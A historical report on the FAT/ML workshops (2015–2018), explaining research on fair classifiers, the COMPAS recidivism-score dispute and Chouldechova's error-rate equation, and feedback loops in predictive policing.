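# The FAT/ML workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, 2015 to 2018

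## How the series began and the 2015 workshop at ICML in Lille

FAT/ML (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning) was a yearly research workshop on the problems that arise when software helps make decisions about people. A machine-learning program finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, for example to help decide who gets a loan or a job interview, or where police patrol. If past decisions were unfair, the patterns can be unfair too. The workshop first met in Montreal in 2014, then in Lille (2015), New York (2016), Halifax (2017) and Stockholm (2018). A separate conference, FAT*, began in February 2018 and became ACM FAccT in 2020.

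In 2015 FAT/ML was co-located with ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, in Lille, which means it was a small meeting held alongside the conference with its own organisers and programme. ICML accepted 270 of 1,037 submitted papers that year, according to its conference booklet (ICML 2015). ICML's *Call for Workshops* invited researchers to propose one- or two-day meetings on a topic of their choice, to run on 10 and 11 July. FAT/ML was non-archival, meaning that its papers did not count as formally published and could be published again elsewhere. This matters because computer science conferences often refuse work that has already appeared in print. By contrast, researchr's *icml 2015* lists formal proceedings for two other workshops held in Lille on 11 July, one on medical imaging and one on interactive systems.

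Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt started the series on Friday 12 December 2014 with a one-day workshop at NIPS (now NeurIPS), another large machine-learning conference. Early that year President Obama had called for a 90-day review of big data. The resulting White House report, "Big Data: Seizing Opportunities, Preserving Values", warned that decisions informed by data could discriminate even where nobody intended it. In *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, Hardt and Barocas presented their workshop as a response to such worries. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who sat on the closing panel, wrote in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) that people from law, computer science and policy attended. She recalled that when she took up these questions in 2011, nobody else was considering them, as far as she knew.

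### Protected attributes and the 80% rule

A protected attribute is a trait that the law forbids as a basis for discrimination. In the United States, these traits generally include race, ethnicity, sex, religion, national origin and age in areas such as employment, housing and lending, according to course notes from Carnegie Mellon University. Deleting the attribute from the data rarely prevents discrimination, because other entries, such as a postcode or work history, carry much of the same information.

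The 80% rule is a US employment guideline for spotting discrimination from results alone. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer accepts 60 of the men and 30 of the women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5. A ratio under 0.8 counts as a sign of discrimination, so this employer fails and would have needed to accept at least 48 women to pass. The calculation leaves out whether the two groups were equally qualified. Researchers also use the difference between the two rates, here 30 percentage points. They have several names for this difference, which this report calls the "acceptance gap".

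### The call and the programme

Seven people organised the Lille workshop. Barocas (Princeton University) and Hardt (IBM Almaden Research Center) brought in Sorelle Friedler (Haverford College), Joshua Kroll (Princeton), Carlos Scheidegger (University of Arizona), Suresh Venkatasubramanian (University of Utah) and Hanna Wallach (Microsoft Research in New York). All five newcomers had given or co-written talks in Montreal. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian had worked on removing traces of a protected attribute from data. Kroll had worked with Ed Felten on cryptographic proof that an organisation had applied the same algorithm to everyone. Wallach published a near-transcript of her talk as *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*.

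The call for papers for the 2015 workshop survives on a Slovenian blog as *cfp. Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015). The organisers asked how to reach high accuracy while preventing discriminatory bias, which formal definitions of fairness are meaningful, how best to represent the way a model arrived at a result, and whether anyone could certify that an output had an explanation. They also asked how to weigh a modeller's need for data on race or sex against the limits on collecting it, and what researchers owe to the people whose lives their models affect. Neither of these last two questions has a direct counterpart on the 2014 list that NeurIPS keeps.

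Papers had to be anonymous and no longer than four pages, plus one page of references. They were due on 1 May, and the organisers promised decisions by 10 May. ICML had planned to approve workshops only on 20 March, so authors had at most about six weeks to prepare their papers.

The workshop took place on Saturday 11 July 2015. ICML's schedule has four invited talks in the morning:

- Nick Diakopoulos on algorithmic accountability and transparency in journalism
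- Sara Hajian on data mining that respects both privacy and non-discrimination
- Salvatore Ruggieri on using privacy attacks and anonymisation methods to discover discrimination
- Toshihiro Kamishima and Kazuto Fukuchi on future directions for fairness-aware data mining, including recommendation and causality

Four contributed papers, selected by review, filled the afternoon at half-hour intervals. Venkatasubramanian then moderated a closing panel of Fernando Diaz, Friedler, Mykola Pechenizkiy and Wallach. The organisers seem never to have published the number of submissions or attendees, and nobody appears to have written up the day as O'Neil had done for Montreal.

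Every invited talk except Diakopoulos's came out of discrimination-aware data mining, then a seven-year-old line of research. *Learning Fair Classifiers* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015), a text connected with one of the afternoon's papers, credits Dino Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Franco Turini with starting it. In 2008 those three proposed a measure of discrimination for rule-based classifiers and tried it on 1,000 credit records. Pechenizkiy co-wrote a discrimination-aware decision tree in 2010, and Hajian and Kamishima had each published methods for limiting discrimination by 2011. Researchers had therefore been discussing these questions well before 2014, mostly at data-mining conferences, and the newer FAT/ML group gave them most of the morning in Lille.

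### What fairness costs in accuracy

All four contributed papers dealt with the first question in the call, how to keep a classifier accurate while making it less discriminatory. (A classifier is a program that sorts cases into two or more groups, such as "accept" and "reject".) At least three of the four teams used the same data, an extract from the 1994 US census known as Adult or Census Income. The task is to use details such as age, education and job to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the version that Zafar and colleagues used, 9,539 of 30,527 men (31.2%) and 1,669 of 14,695 women (11.4%) earned more than that. The women's rate is 0.36 times the men's, so a classifier that got every person right would fail the 80% rule by a wide margin.

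If the labels are right and the two groups differ, equal acceptance rates reduce accuracy because some answers must be wrong. Indrė Žliobaitė, then at Aalto University in Finland, set out how many in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (2015). The paper built on an earlier result by Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy about an imaginary "oracle" that knows every true label. The oracle closes the gap in acceptance rates with the fewest errors by changing decisions in the smaller group, which on the Adult data means accepting extra women. Women are about a third of the people and the gap is 19.9 percentage points, so the oracle has to mislabel between 6 and 7% of everyone. Closing half the gap would require half as many errors.

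Her main point was that researchers were comparing methods by plotting accuracy against the acceptance gap, and she showed that both numbers change when a classifier simply accepts more or fewer people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to each of two lenders. Lender A accepts 60 men and 30 women, a gap of 30 points. Lender B accepts 20 men and 2 women, a gap of 18 points. B looks fairer by the raw gap, but it accepted only 22 people, so its gap was within 4 points of the 22 it would have reached by accepting only men. A accepted 90 people, so its gap could have reached 90 points.

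Žliobaitė's correction is to divide the gap d by that worst case:

δ = d / d_max, where d_max = min(π/α, (1 − π)/(1 − α))

Here π is the share of all applicants who are accepted, and α is the favoured group's share of applicants. Lender A scores 0.30/0.90 = 0.33 and lender B scores 0.18/0.22 = 0.82. She compared the worst case to a supposedly fictional evacuation of the Titanic in which every first-class passenger boards a lifeboat before anyone from third class.

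Raw accuracy can also mislead when acceptance rates differ. If one applicant in four would repay, a lender who rejects everybody is right 75% of the time without any skill. Žliobaitė recommended Cohen's kappa, κ = (A − R)/(1 − R), where A is the classifier's accuracy and R is the accuracy of random guessing at the same acceptance rate. The lender who rejects everybody gets κ = 0. One who accepts a quarter of the applicants and is right 80% of the time, only five points more, gets (0.80 − 0.625)/0.375, or about 0.47, nearly half the maximum possible improvement over random guessing. She added that when the acceptance rate is fixed in advance, raw accuracies are comparable and this correction is unnecessary.

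The correction changed the results on real data. A naive Bayes classifier (a simple probabilistic method) with access to each person's sex had a gap of 13.5 points, compared with 19.9 in the data, but it also accepted far fewer people, 15.4% against 24.7%. After normalising, its discrimination was 0.60, compared with 0.54 in the data, so the classifier had increased discrimination even though the gap was smaller. Removing sex from the inputs of logistic regression, another standard method, reduced discrimination only from 0.61 to 0.60.

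"Massaging", an older technique that edits the training labels before the classifier learns from them, did help. It relabels the lowest-ranked accepted men as rejected and the same number of the highest-ranked rejected women as accepted. With logistic regression, the gap fell from 18.3 points to 6.9, normalised discrimination fell from 0.61 to 0.21, and accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.5%. The oracle would lose nearly 4 points of accuracy for the same reduction. Massaging probably lost less because a real classifier's decisions near its cut-off are already uncertain, so changing them has little effect on accuracy. But massaging was imprecise, and at some acceptance rates it overshot and favoured women.

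### Building fairness into the classifier, or adding it afterwards

Zafar and his colleagues, at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, left the data alone and changed the training. Many classifiers work by drawing a boundary through the space of possible applicants and accepting everyone on one side of it. The obvious move would be to require that the boundary satisfy the 80% rule. That makes the search for the best boundary non-convex, which in practice means slow and liable to get stuck on a poor answer. They limited a covariance instead:

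−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) · d(xᵢ) ≤ c

For each of the N people in the training data, zᵢ is the protected attribute (1 for a man and 0 for a woman, say) and d(xᵢ) is the person's distance from the boundary, positive on the accepting side and negative on the other. The average of zᵢ across everyone is z̄. The sum is positive if men are on average further toward the accepting side than women. Training looks for the most accurate boundary that keeps the sum within c of zero, so a smaller c is stricter. The problem stays convex for common methods such as logistic regression and support vector machines, and the trained classifier doesn't need anyone's sex as an input.

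A classifier can satisfy the covariance constraint and still break the 80% rule, because covariance depends on people's average distance from the decision boundary, while the rule depends on how many fall on each side. Suppose three men are at distances +1, +1 and −2, and three women are at +2, −1 and −1. Both groups average zero, so the covariance is zero and the constraint is fully satisfied. But two of the three men are accepted and only one of the three women, a ratio of 0.5 where the rule requires at least 0.8. Zafar and colleagues relied on experiments to show that the two measures move together in practice, and *Lecture 5* from their own institute, MPI-SWS, describes the covariance as "a proxy measure".

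They ran those experiments on three artificial data sets of 1,000 people each, on the Adult data set with sex as the protected attribute, and on data about 1,000 German bank customers with age as the protected attribute. They split each set ten times into 70% for training and 30% for testing. They plotted the loss of accuracy as curves and gave no figures in the text, saying only that the loss was "often" minimal. On the artificial data, it stopped being minimal as the protected attribute tracked the label more closely, because each step towards equality then reduced accuracy more. On Adult, their constrained classifiers clearly beat Kamishima's 2011 method, which adds a penalty for unfairness during training. On the German data, the two methods performed about equally well.

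They also reversed the problem for firms that need to limit the increase in training loss (the penalty for errors). The firm sets the largest increase it will tolerate, and the method finds the fairest boundary within that limit. Another variant protects specified individuals from rejection, such as every man the unconstrained classifier would have accepted, so the method can narrow the gap only by accepting more people.

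Benjamin Fish, Jeremy Kun and Ádám Lelkes, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, made their correction after training. The abstract of their Lille paper, *Fair boosting*, describes a study of AdaBoost, a well-known algorithm that combines many crude rules into one weighted vote. *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy* (Fish, Kun and Lelkes, 2016), the longer version, gives the details. They used the vote's margin to measure confidence, from −1 (unanimous rejection) to +1 (unanimous acceptance). Mistakes cluster around zero, so they lowered the threshold for the protected group alone, accepting any woman who scored above −λ instead of above 0, and chose λ to equalize the acceptance rates. The women who gain are those the classifier had rejected with the least confidence. Anyone can adjust λ later without retraining.

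On the census data, with sex as the protected attribute, they reported these results:

| Method | Error | Acceptance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost, unmodified | 15.3% | 18.6 |
| Shifted boundary | 18.2% | 0.1 |
| Random massaging of training labels | 18.6% | 3.8 |
| Fairness built into each crude rule | 18.6% | 6.8 |
| Accepting rejected women at random | 20.8% | 0.9 |
| Learning Fair Representations (2013) | 23.0% | 0.2 |
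| Discrimination-aware decision tree (2010) | 16.0% | 0.9 |

Equalizing acceptance rates lowered accuracy by about three points. In the Lille abstract, the three had claimed to beat the state of the art on this data set. The longer version made an exception for the 2010 decision tree, which nearly closed the gap in acceptance rates with much lower error. They discounted the tree because, they said, its gap varied at least ten times as much between runs. Their own table shows it varying only about twice as much, with standard deviations of 1.5 points for the tree and 0.7 for the shifted AdaBoost.

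Accepting women at random had lower error than the 2013 method, even though it takes no account of who might deserve acceptance. Fish and colleagues compared it to giving a raise to a random group of women to close a pay gap. A method can therefore score well on both accuracy and equal rates without being fair in any sense an applicant would recognise.

As a remedy, they proposed an extra test, though only as a minimum requirement, since real prejudice is seldom random. A researcher adds an invented attribute with no bearing on income, uses it to mark half the people as the protected group, and flips 20% of that group's positive labels to negative. The researcher then trains a classifier on the altered data and measures what share of the truly positive people in the group it still identifies. Unmodified AdaBoost identified 44%, random acceptance 47% and the shifted boundary 55%.

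Unlike the covariance method, the shifted boundary requires its users to know each applicant's sex and hold men and women to different cut-offs. That may itself be unlawful in lending or hiring.

### Whether the labels are right

Žliobaitė assumed that the labels were objectively correct, as when a record shows whether someone repaid a loan, so any prediction that differed from them was a real mistake. Fish and colleagues assumed that past bias had distorted the labels. In that case "only a biased classifier could achieve perfect accuracy", and part of their three-point loss in accuracy may not be a real loss. Nobody can say how much, because there is no unbiased record to check against. Zafar and colleagues treated the labels as true and left biased ones for future work. The three papers use the same data set and terms, but "accuracy lost" does not mean the same thing in all of them, and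 this difference matters more than the choice of algorithm.

Hardt, one of the workshop's founders, had doubted before the series began that equal acceptance rates ensure fairness. In 2012 he, Cynthia Dwork and three others published "Fairness through awareness", in which, as Fish and colleagues noted, they listed ways to equalise the rates and still discriminate seriously. In *Approaching fairness* (2016), Hardt argued that demographic parity, as equal rates are usually called, "not only cripples machine learning, it also fails to guarantee fairness". The random-acceptance result from Lille is good evidence for the second claim. Žliobaitė had already remarked that forcing rates to be equal, whatever else is known about the applicants, amounts to affirmative action, which a society might want for legal or political reasons. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), Chen, Johansson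 and Sontag questioned the trade-off between fairness and accuracy itself. They argued that unfairness caused by small samples or unmeasured variables should be addressed by collecting more data rather than by constraining the model.

The remaining Lille paper was Zubin Jelveh and Michael Luca's "Towards Diagnosing Accuracy Loss in Discrimination-Aware Classification: An Application to Predictive Policing". Predictive policing uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. Judging by its title, the paper examined the same trade-off in a setting where the labels are especially doubtful, since police records reflect where officers looked as well as what people did. Jelveh and Luca do not seem to have published it in full.

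Two of the other papers were later published elsewhere, as the non-archival rule allowed. *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy* appeared in the proceedings of the 2016 SIAM International Conference on Data Mining, with support vector machines and logistic regression added to the boosting. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019) published the covariance method in *Fairness Constraints*, a 42-page article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Hardt handled the article as editor.

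## The 2016 workshop in New York, alongside the Data Transparency Lab

The third FAT/ML workshop took place in New York on Friday 18 November 2016. The organisers co-located it with the conference of the Data Transparency Lab (DTL), a non-academic event on privacy and transparency, and with the first Workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency (DAT). FAT/ML was not part of ICML this time, although ICML had met in the same city that June. ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) lists that year's ICML workshops on 23 and 24 June.

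Alan Mislove of Northeastern University and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton organised DAT, according to NYU ITP, and held it the day after FAT/ML. According to *The workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency*, the announcement from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, FAT/ML was for techniques that developers could use to make their own systems fairer, while DAT was for people who study existing systems, typically "from the outside", without the owner's help. DAT's organisers accepted 15 papers and arranged them into five panels, in which commenters who had read the papers led most of the discussion.

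DAT was originally due to meet at Columbia University. The organisers announced a move to New York University (NYU) in CITP's *Sign up now for the first workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency*. They said a limited budget had made it hard to find a venue in the city, and thanked FAT/ML's Solon Barocas for his help. DTL kept its hack day at Columbia on the same Saturday (*Hackathon*). FAT/ML's own call gives only the city.

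### The call and the organisers

The neighbouring events influenced which papers the organisers wanted. In FAT/ML's *Call for Papers* (2016), they welcomed papers on any of the workshop's three themes, but "especially those that provide a bridge to empirical studies" of systems already in use. The contributed papers in Lille had mostly reported tests of new classifiers on old census data.

Many of the questions in the call concerned access. The organisers asked whether anyone could prove that an algorithm behaves in a certain way without revealing the algorithm, and how outsiders could reliably test a system when they see only its inputs and outputs. They also asked for definitions of discrimination that go beyond the 80% rule. They questioned their own project too, asking who decides what is fair once fairness becomes a goal for machine learning, and whether it is dangerous to turn fairness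 into a computational problem.

All seven Lille organisers except Carlos Scheidegger returned. Barocas had moved to Microsoft Research in New York, Hardt to Google and Kroll to the internet company Cloudflare. Friedler, Venkatasubramanian and Wallach had the same employers as before.

Friedler and Venkatasubramanian chaired the programme committee, the group that reviews submissions. The call names 13 members, including the chairs. The members included Salvatore Ruggieri and Sara Hajian, who had both given invited talks in Lille, and two people who worked at neither a university nor a company, Kristian Lum of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group and David Robinson of Upturn.

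Review was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. The page limit and the non-archival rule were the same as for Lille. The organisers would choose which accepted papers became talks and which became posters. They set a submission deadline of 9 September and promised decisions by 7 October, giving reviewers four weeks, compared with nine days for Lille. SoGood's *Related events*, a page from a workshop on data science for social good, lists the deadline as 16 September, so the organisers probably extended it by a week.

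Several of the organisers were also editing a special issue of the journal *Big Data* called "Social and Technical Trade-Offs", and they encouraged people to submit "especially well developed papers" there as well as to the workshop. Manuscripts were due on 15 September, three weeks before the workshop's decisions, so people had to submit to the journal before learning how the workshop's reviewers had judged their papers.

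### ProPublica and the COMPAS score

On 23 May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published "Machine Bias", an investigation by Julia Angwin and three colleagues. They studied COMPAS, a tool sold by the company Northpointe that rates from 1 to 10 how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Courts can consult such scores when deciding on bail, parole or, in some states, a sentence. ProPublica obtained scores given to defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked which of them had reoffended within two years.

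Two weeks before the workshop, Sandy Mayson put the central finding about COMPAS on a slide in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2016). Among people who did not go on to reoffend, black defendants were "almost twice as likely as whites to be labeled a higher risk". Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS more often labeled white defendants low-risk. Its overall accuracy was about the same for both groups, around 65% according to slides from the University of Toronto.

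Northpointe replied that the score was fair by another test, because roughly the same share of the people COMPAS labelled high risk reoffended in each group. ProPublica had used the same records, but had looked at the people who did not reoffend and counted how many of them had been labelled high risk.

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, explained how both could be right. She posted a short paper, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), in October, when authors accepted by FAT/ML were preparing their final copies, although the text does not name the workshop. She published an expanded version under the same title (Chouldechova, 2017), with data on 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants. The first three rows below are her figures, which count any score above 4 as high risk, and the last row follows from them.

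| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share labelled high risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who did reoffend, share labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those labelled high risk, share who reoffended | about 63% | about 59% |

### Why the error rates had to differ

The standard names for the table's rows are, in order, the base rate (p), which is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted, the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and the positive predictive value (PPV). Northpointe's test, which researchers call predictive parity, requires PPV to be equal across groups. ProPublica's comparison amounts to requiring equal FPR and FNR across groups, which Chouldechova calls error rate balance.

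The four numbers depend on one another. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score labels a share (1 − FNR) of them high risk. So the number of correct high-risk labels is

TP = pN × (1 − FNR)

Of all the high-risk labels, a share PPV are correct and a share (1 − PPV) are wrong. The number of wrong ones is therefore

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate is the number of wrong labels divided by the number of people who did not reoffend, (1 − p)N. Substituting and cancelling N gives Chouldechova's equation:

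FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

She wrote that the equation was "straightforward to show". Carnegie Mellon University's *Algorithmic Fairness (Lecture 15)* (2021) has a longer proof with the comment "maybe it's straightforward for Alex".

For example, a score could have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 3,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 1,500 people reoffend and the score flags 1,050 of them. For 60% of flags to be correct, it must flag 1,750 people in total, including 700 of the 1,500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.47. In the second group the base rate is 0.4, so 1,200 people reoffend and the score flags 840 of them. It must flag 1,400 people in total, including 560 of the 1,800 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.31.

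The example holds however the score works and whether or not its designer used race. If base rates differ and PPV is equal, at least one of the two error rates must differ, unless the score's high-risk labels are never wrong. COMPAS's high-risk labels were often wrong. Northpointe could not have fixed the imbalance with a better questionnaire while keeping predictive parity, unless the questionnaire had made those labels perfect.

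Chouldechova made an error in her short paper that she corrected in the longer one. She started from calibration, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate whatever their group, and wrote that a calibrated score must also have equal PPV across groups. But a calibrated score with several levels can have a different PPV in each group. Suppose that in both groups, half of the people who score 7 reoffend and 80% of those who score 10 do. If one group's high-risk members are split evenly between 7 and 10, its PPV is 65%. If three quarters of the other group's high-risk members score 7 and the rest score 10, its PPV is 57.5%.

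Her equation still rules out combining predictive parity with equal error rates. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan addressed calibration itself in a paper posted in September 2016. They compared average scores instead of high-risk labels, and showed that a calibrated score cannot in general have the same average in both groups for reoffenders and also for non-reoffenders.

### Objections to ProPublica's reading

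Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp objected that ProPublica had used the wrong test. Researchers in educational and psychological testing already had an accepted standard, calibration, and COMPAS met it. Chouldechova's plots support this finding, as well as Northpointe's claim of predictive parity for cut-offs of 4 and above. But neither reply disproves ProPublica's error rates. They show that COMPAS passes other tests, and statistics cannot determine which test should matter to a court.

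Other critics thought ProPublica's cut-off for high risk was too low and that 7 would be better. Chouldechova found that error rates still differed substantially at 7. A cut-off that high also misses more people who will reoffend, and according to the studies she cites, each such miss costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm.

A third possibility is that the disparity reflects some other difference between the groups, such as longer criminal records. She tested this with a regression on the defendants who did not reoffend. Before adjustment, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high. These factors therefore explain only part of the disparity.

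The most serious difficulty, which affects every party to the dispute, is that the records show whom the authorities caught rather than who committed a crime. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova quotes, US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Some of the "false positives" may therefore have reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from the other, the base rates are also wrong, and nobody can correct them from the same data. The same problem of untrustworthy labels came up at the Lille workshop, but here it can affect people's liberty.

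According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, using a score can also prevent anyone from gathering the evidence needed to check it. If a court jails everyone with a high-risk score until trial, no one can observe how many would have stayed out of trouble.

### What unequal errors do to sentences

Whether unequal error rates harm anyone depends on how a court uses the label. Chouldechova considered a simple rule that gives a lighter penalty for low risk and a heavier one for high risk. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between groups equals the difference between the two penalties times the difference in false positive rates. If the penalties were zero and 12 months in jail, black defendants in this group would serve on average 12 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about 2.6 months, more than white defendants. Among people who do reoffend, black defendants would serve on average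 12 × (0.48 − 0.28), or 2.4 months, more. These differences would arise even though a high-risk label is about equally reliable for black and white defendants.

In the longer paper she applied this rule to the Broward County defendants, using sentence ranges modelled on Pennsylvania's guidelines. Black defendants received longer average sentences for every grade of offence except the most serious, where the sample was too small to tell. The sentences were hypothetical because the data lacked information needed to apply the guidelines exactly. The argument reverses where a high score brings help instead of punishment, as with a federal tool meant to guide supervision after conviction.

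A designer could keep PPV equal and also equalise the false positive rates. Chouldechova calculated that the false negative rate for black defendants would then have to rise to about 70%, so the score would miss most of those who went on to reoffend. Keeping PPV equal and matching the false negative rates instead would leave the false positive rates unequal. She leaned towards giving up equal PPV, at least in some cases, so that both error rates could be equal. A designer could do this by setting a separate cut-off for each race, but that raises the same legal problem as the separate cut-offs for men and women that Fish and colleagues had proposed in Lille.

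Equal error rates are also a weak guarantee by themselves. The Carnegie Mellon notes give the example of a judge who rolls a 20-sided die for each defendant and detains only those who get a 1. For every group, the false positive rate is 5% and the false negative rate is 95%. At the Lille workshop, random acceptance had shown that equal acceptance rates have the same weakness.

Chouldechova did not want courts to abandon risk scores. She cited a large body of research showing that statistical tools tend to be more accurate than professional judgement, and studies of whether human decisions are themselves biased.

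### Police stops, fair learning and diverse samples

FAT/ML posted slides from two talks under the workshop's date. Ravi Shroff of NYU gave one of them, on "stop-and-frisk", the police practice of briefly detaining people on suspicion and patting them down for weapons. *Combatting Police Discrimination in The Age of Big Data* (Shroff, Goel and colleagues, 2016) estimated how likely each stop was to find what the officer suspected, using only information available before the stop. When police stopped black people for suspected weapons, 49% of the stops had less than a 1% chance of finding one, compared with 34% for Hispanic people and 19% for white people.

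Police could use such estimates to avoid pointless stops. The researchers also wanted courts to use them when judging whether officers had reasonable grounds for a stop and whether a department had discriminated. The researchers called this evidence of discrimination circumstantial, but thought it could rebut the common defence that racial disparities come from aggressive policing in high-crime areas. The statistical model was a way to check human decisions, which is close to what the organisers had meant by a bridge to empirical work.

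Jamie Morgenstern of the University of Pennsylvania asked what a system must give up to be fair while it is still learning. In *Fairness in Learning* (Morgenstern, Joseph and colleagues, 2016), a lender sees one applicant from each of k groups every day and lends to one of them. The lender then learns roughly how good that applicant was, but nothing about the others. A lender who starts with a low opinion of one group may therefore never lend to its members and never find out that the opinion was wrong.

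Their rule is that, on every day and with high probability, a better applicant must have at least as good a chance of getting the loan as a worse one. The lender therefore can't favour anyone until it is confident who is better, and until then it must give some loans to people it only suspects are worse. The team measured the effect as "regret", the total shortfall compared with always picking the best applicant. When the lender knows only each applicant's group, regret over T days with k groups grows roughly as √(kT) without the rule and √(k³T) with it. The rule therefore multiplies regret by about k, which is tenfold with ten groups.

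When the lender also sees details about each applicant, the amount of regret that fairness adds depends on how those details relate to quality. If quality is a weighted sum of d features, the added regret is manageable. If an applicant is good only when several yes-or-no features are all present, the regret of any fair method must grow as 2 to the power d, a factor of over a million for 20 features. The rule is based on the assumption that "quality" is the right basis for a decision. It permits very unequal outcomes between groups if their measured quality differs, so it would not have settled the argument over COMPAS.

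The workshop also included *How to be Fair and Diverse?*, in which Celis, Deshpande and colleagues (2016) asked whether a sample from a large data set could represent groups fairly and still cover the variety in the data. People use such samples as summaries and as training data, so a skewed sample can produce a skewed classifier. Celis, Keswani and colleagues (2018), in the longer version, *Fair and Diverse DPP-based Data Summarization*, note that the short version appeared at FAT/ML 2016.

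They used determinantal point processes, a standard way to favour variety. Each item is an arrow whose direction represents its features, and the chance of picking a set of items is proportional to the square of the volume that its arrows span. For two arrows of length 1, that volume is the area of the parallelogram they form, and its square is 1 if they are at right angles and 0.25 if they are 30 degrees apart. Near-duplicates therefore rarely appear together. This variety does not guarantee that women or a racial minority appear in fair numbers, so the team added fairness constraints. Sampling under those constraints can be computationally hard, but by 2018 the team had a fast method that provably works well when the data have a certain property.

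### The Principles for Accountable Algorithms

FAT/ML's website also carried *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, a document for people who build and manage algorithmic systems. It was written by Nicholas Diakopoulos, Friedler and 11 others, including Barocas and Venkatasubramanian. The document is undated, but it probably dates from 2016 or later because it lists Barocas at Microsoft Research, as the 2016 call did.

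The five principles are responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. Diakopoulos, Friedler and their co-authors start from the premise that a human is always responsible, and that "the algorithm did it" is no excuse. They ask developers to write a social impact statement, review it at the design stage, before launch and after launch, and make it public when the system goes live. The steps they suggest include naming a person who will deal with harm, checking a random sample of the data by hand and publishing its error rate, and writing terms of service that let researchers run automated audits. Such terms would have been useful to the people meeting at DAT.

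The document is voluntary, and some of its terms are deliberately vague so that it can apply widely. Under fairness, it tells developers to calculate false positive and false negative rates separately for different groups. Had Northpointe done so with COMPAS, it would have found the disparity before ProPublica did. The document gives no guidance for cases where equalising those rates would make a high-risk label mean different things for different groups.

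## The 2017 workshop at KDD in Halifax and the launch of a separate conference

The fourth FAT/ML workshop was held in Halifax, Nova Scotia, in August 2017, alongside the data-mining conference KDD. It was the last one before the separate FAT* conference began. KDD ran from 13 to 17 August, according to ACM's *KDD 2017 Showcases the Latest in Data Science and Machine Learning* (2017). FAT/ML probably met on Monday 14 August, the same day as KDD's IDEA workshop on interactive data exploration.

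Much of the early research on discriminatory classifiers had been presented at data-mining conferences, and in 2017 the subject reached KDD's main programme. Cynthia Dwork, a co-author of "Fairness through awareness", gave a keynote talk titled "What's Fair?", one of three listed in dblp's *23rd KDD 2017*.

### The feedback loop in predictive policing

Jelveh and Luca's paper at the Lille workshop had already discussed predictive policing. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when forecasting software learns from records that its own forecasts helped to create. Three of the five researchers, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, had helped to organise the Lille workshop.

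Police learn of some crimes from residents' reports and discover others because an officer happens to be there. If a program sends officers where the count of discovered crimes is high, the crimes they discover there add to the count. Earlier work had shown that police can end up returning to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rates are, and Ensign and colleagues wanted to prove why.

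Their model is an urn of coloured balls. The city has two neighbourhoods, A and B, and the urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every patrol works like this:

1. The department draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the patrol to the neighbourhood of that colour.
2. The patrol discovers a crime with a probability equal to that neighbourhood's true crime rate.
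3. If it discovers one, the department adds a ball of the same colour.

The neighbourhood that the patrol did not visit adds nothing to the urn, however much crime happened there.

If the two crime rates are equal, no one can tell this from the records. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, A gets 60% of the patrols at first, so on average 60% of the new balls are red and A's expected share stays at 60%. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the outcome depends on chance in the early draws, and A's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100%.

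Unequal rates make the result worse. For example, a patrol might discover a crime 60% of the time in A and 50% of the time in B. If patrols were allocated in proportion to crime, A would get 6/11 of them, or 54.5%. The table starts with ten balls of each colour and tracks the average growth of each count, ignoring random variation.

| Patrols so far | Recorded crimes in A | Recorded crimes in B | A's share of patrols |
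|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| about 430 | 158 | 100 | 61% |
| about 6,150 | 2,512 | 1,000 | 72% |
| about 86,300 | 39,811 | 10,000 | 80% |

A's share passes 54.5% early on and keeps rising towards 100%. The two counts grow like bank accounts with different interest rates, where the one with the higher rate eventually holds nearly all the money. At 100 patrols a day, reaching the last row would take a little over two years. A's share rises much faster when the crime rates differ more. With rates of 60% and 30%, A would have about 91% of patrols after 1,950 patrols, although its fair share is 67%.

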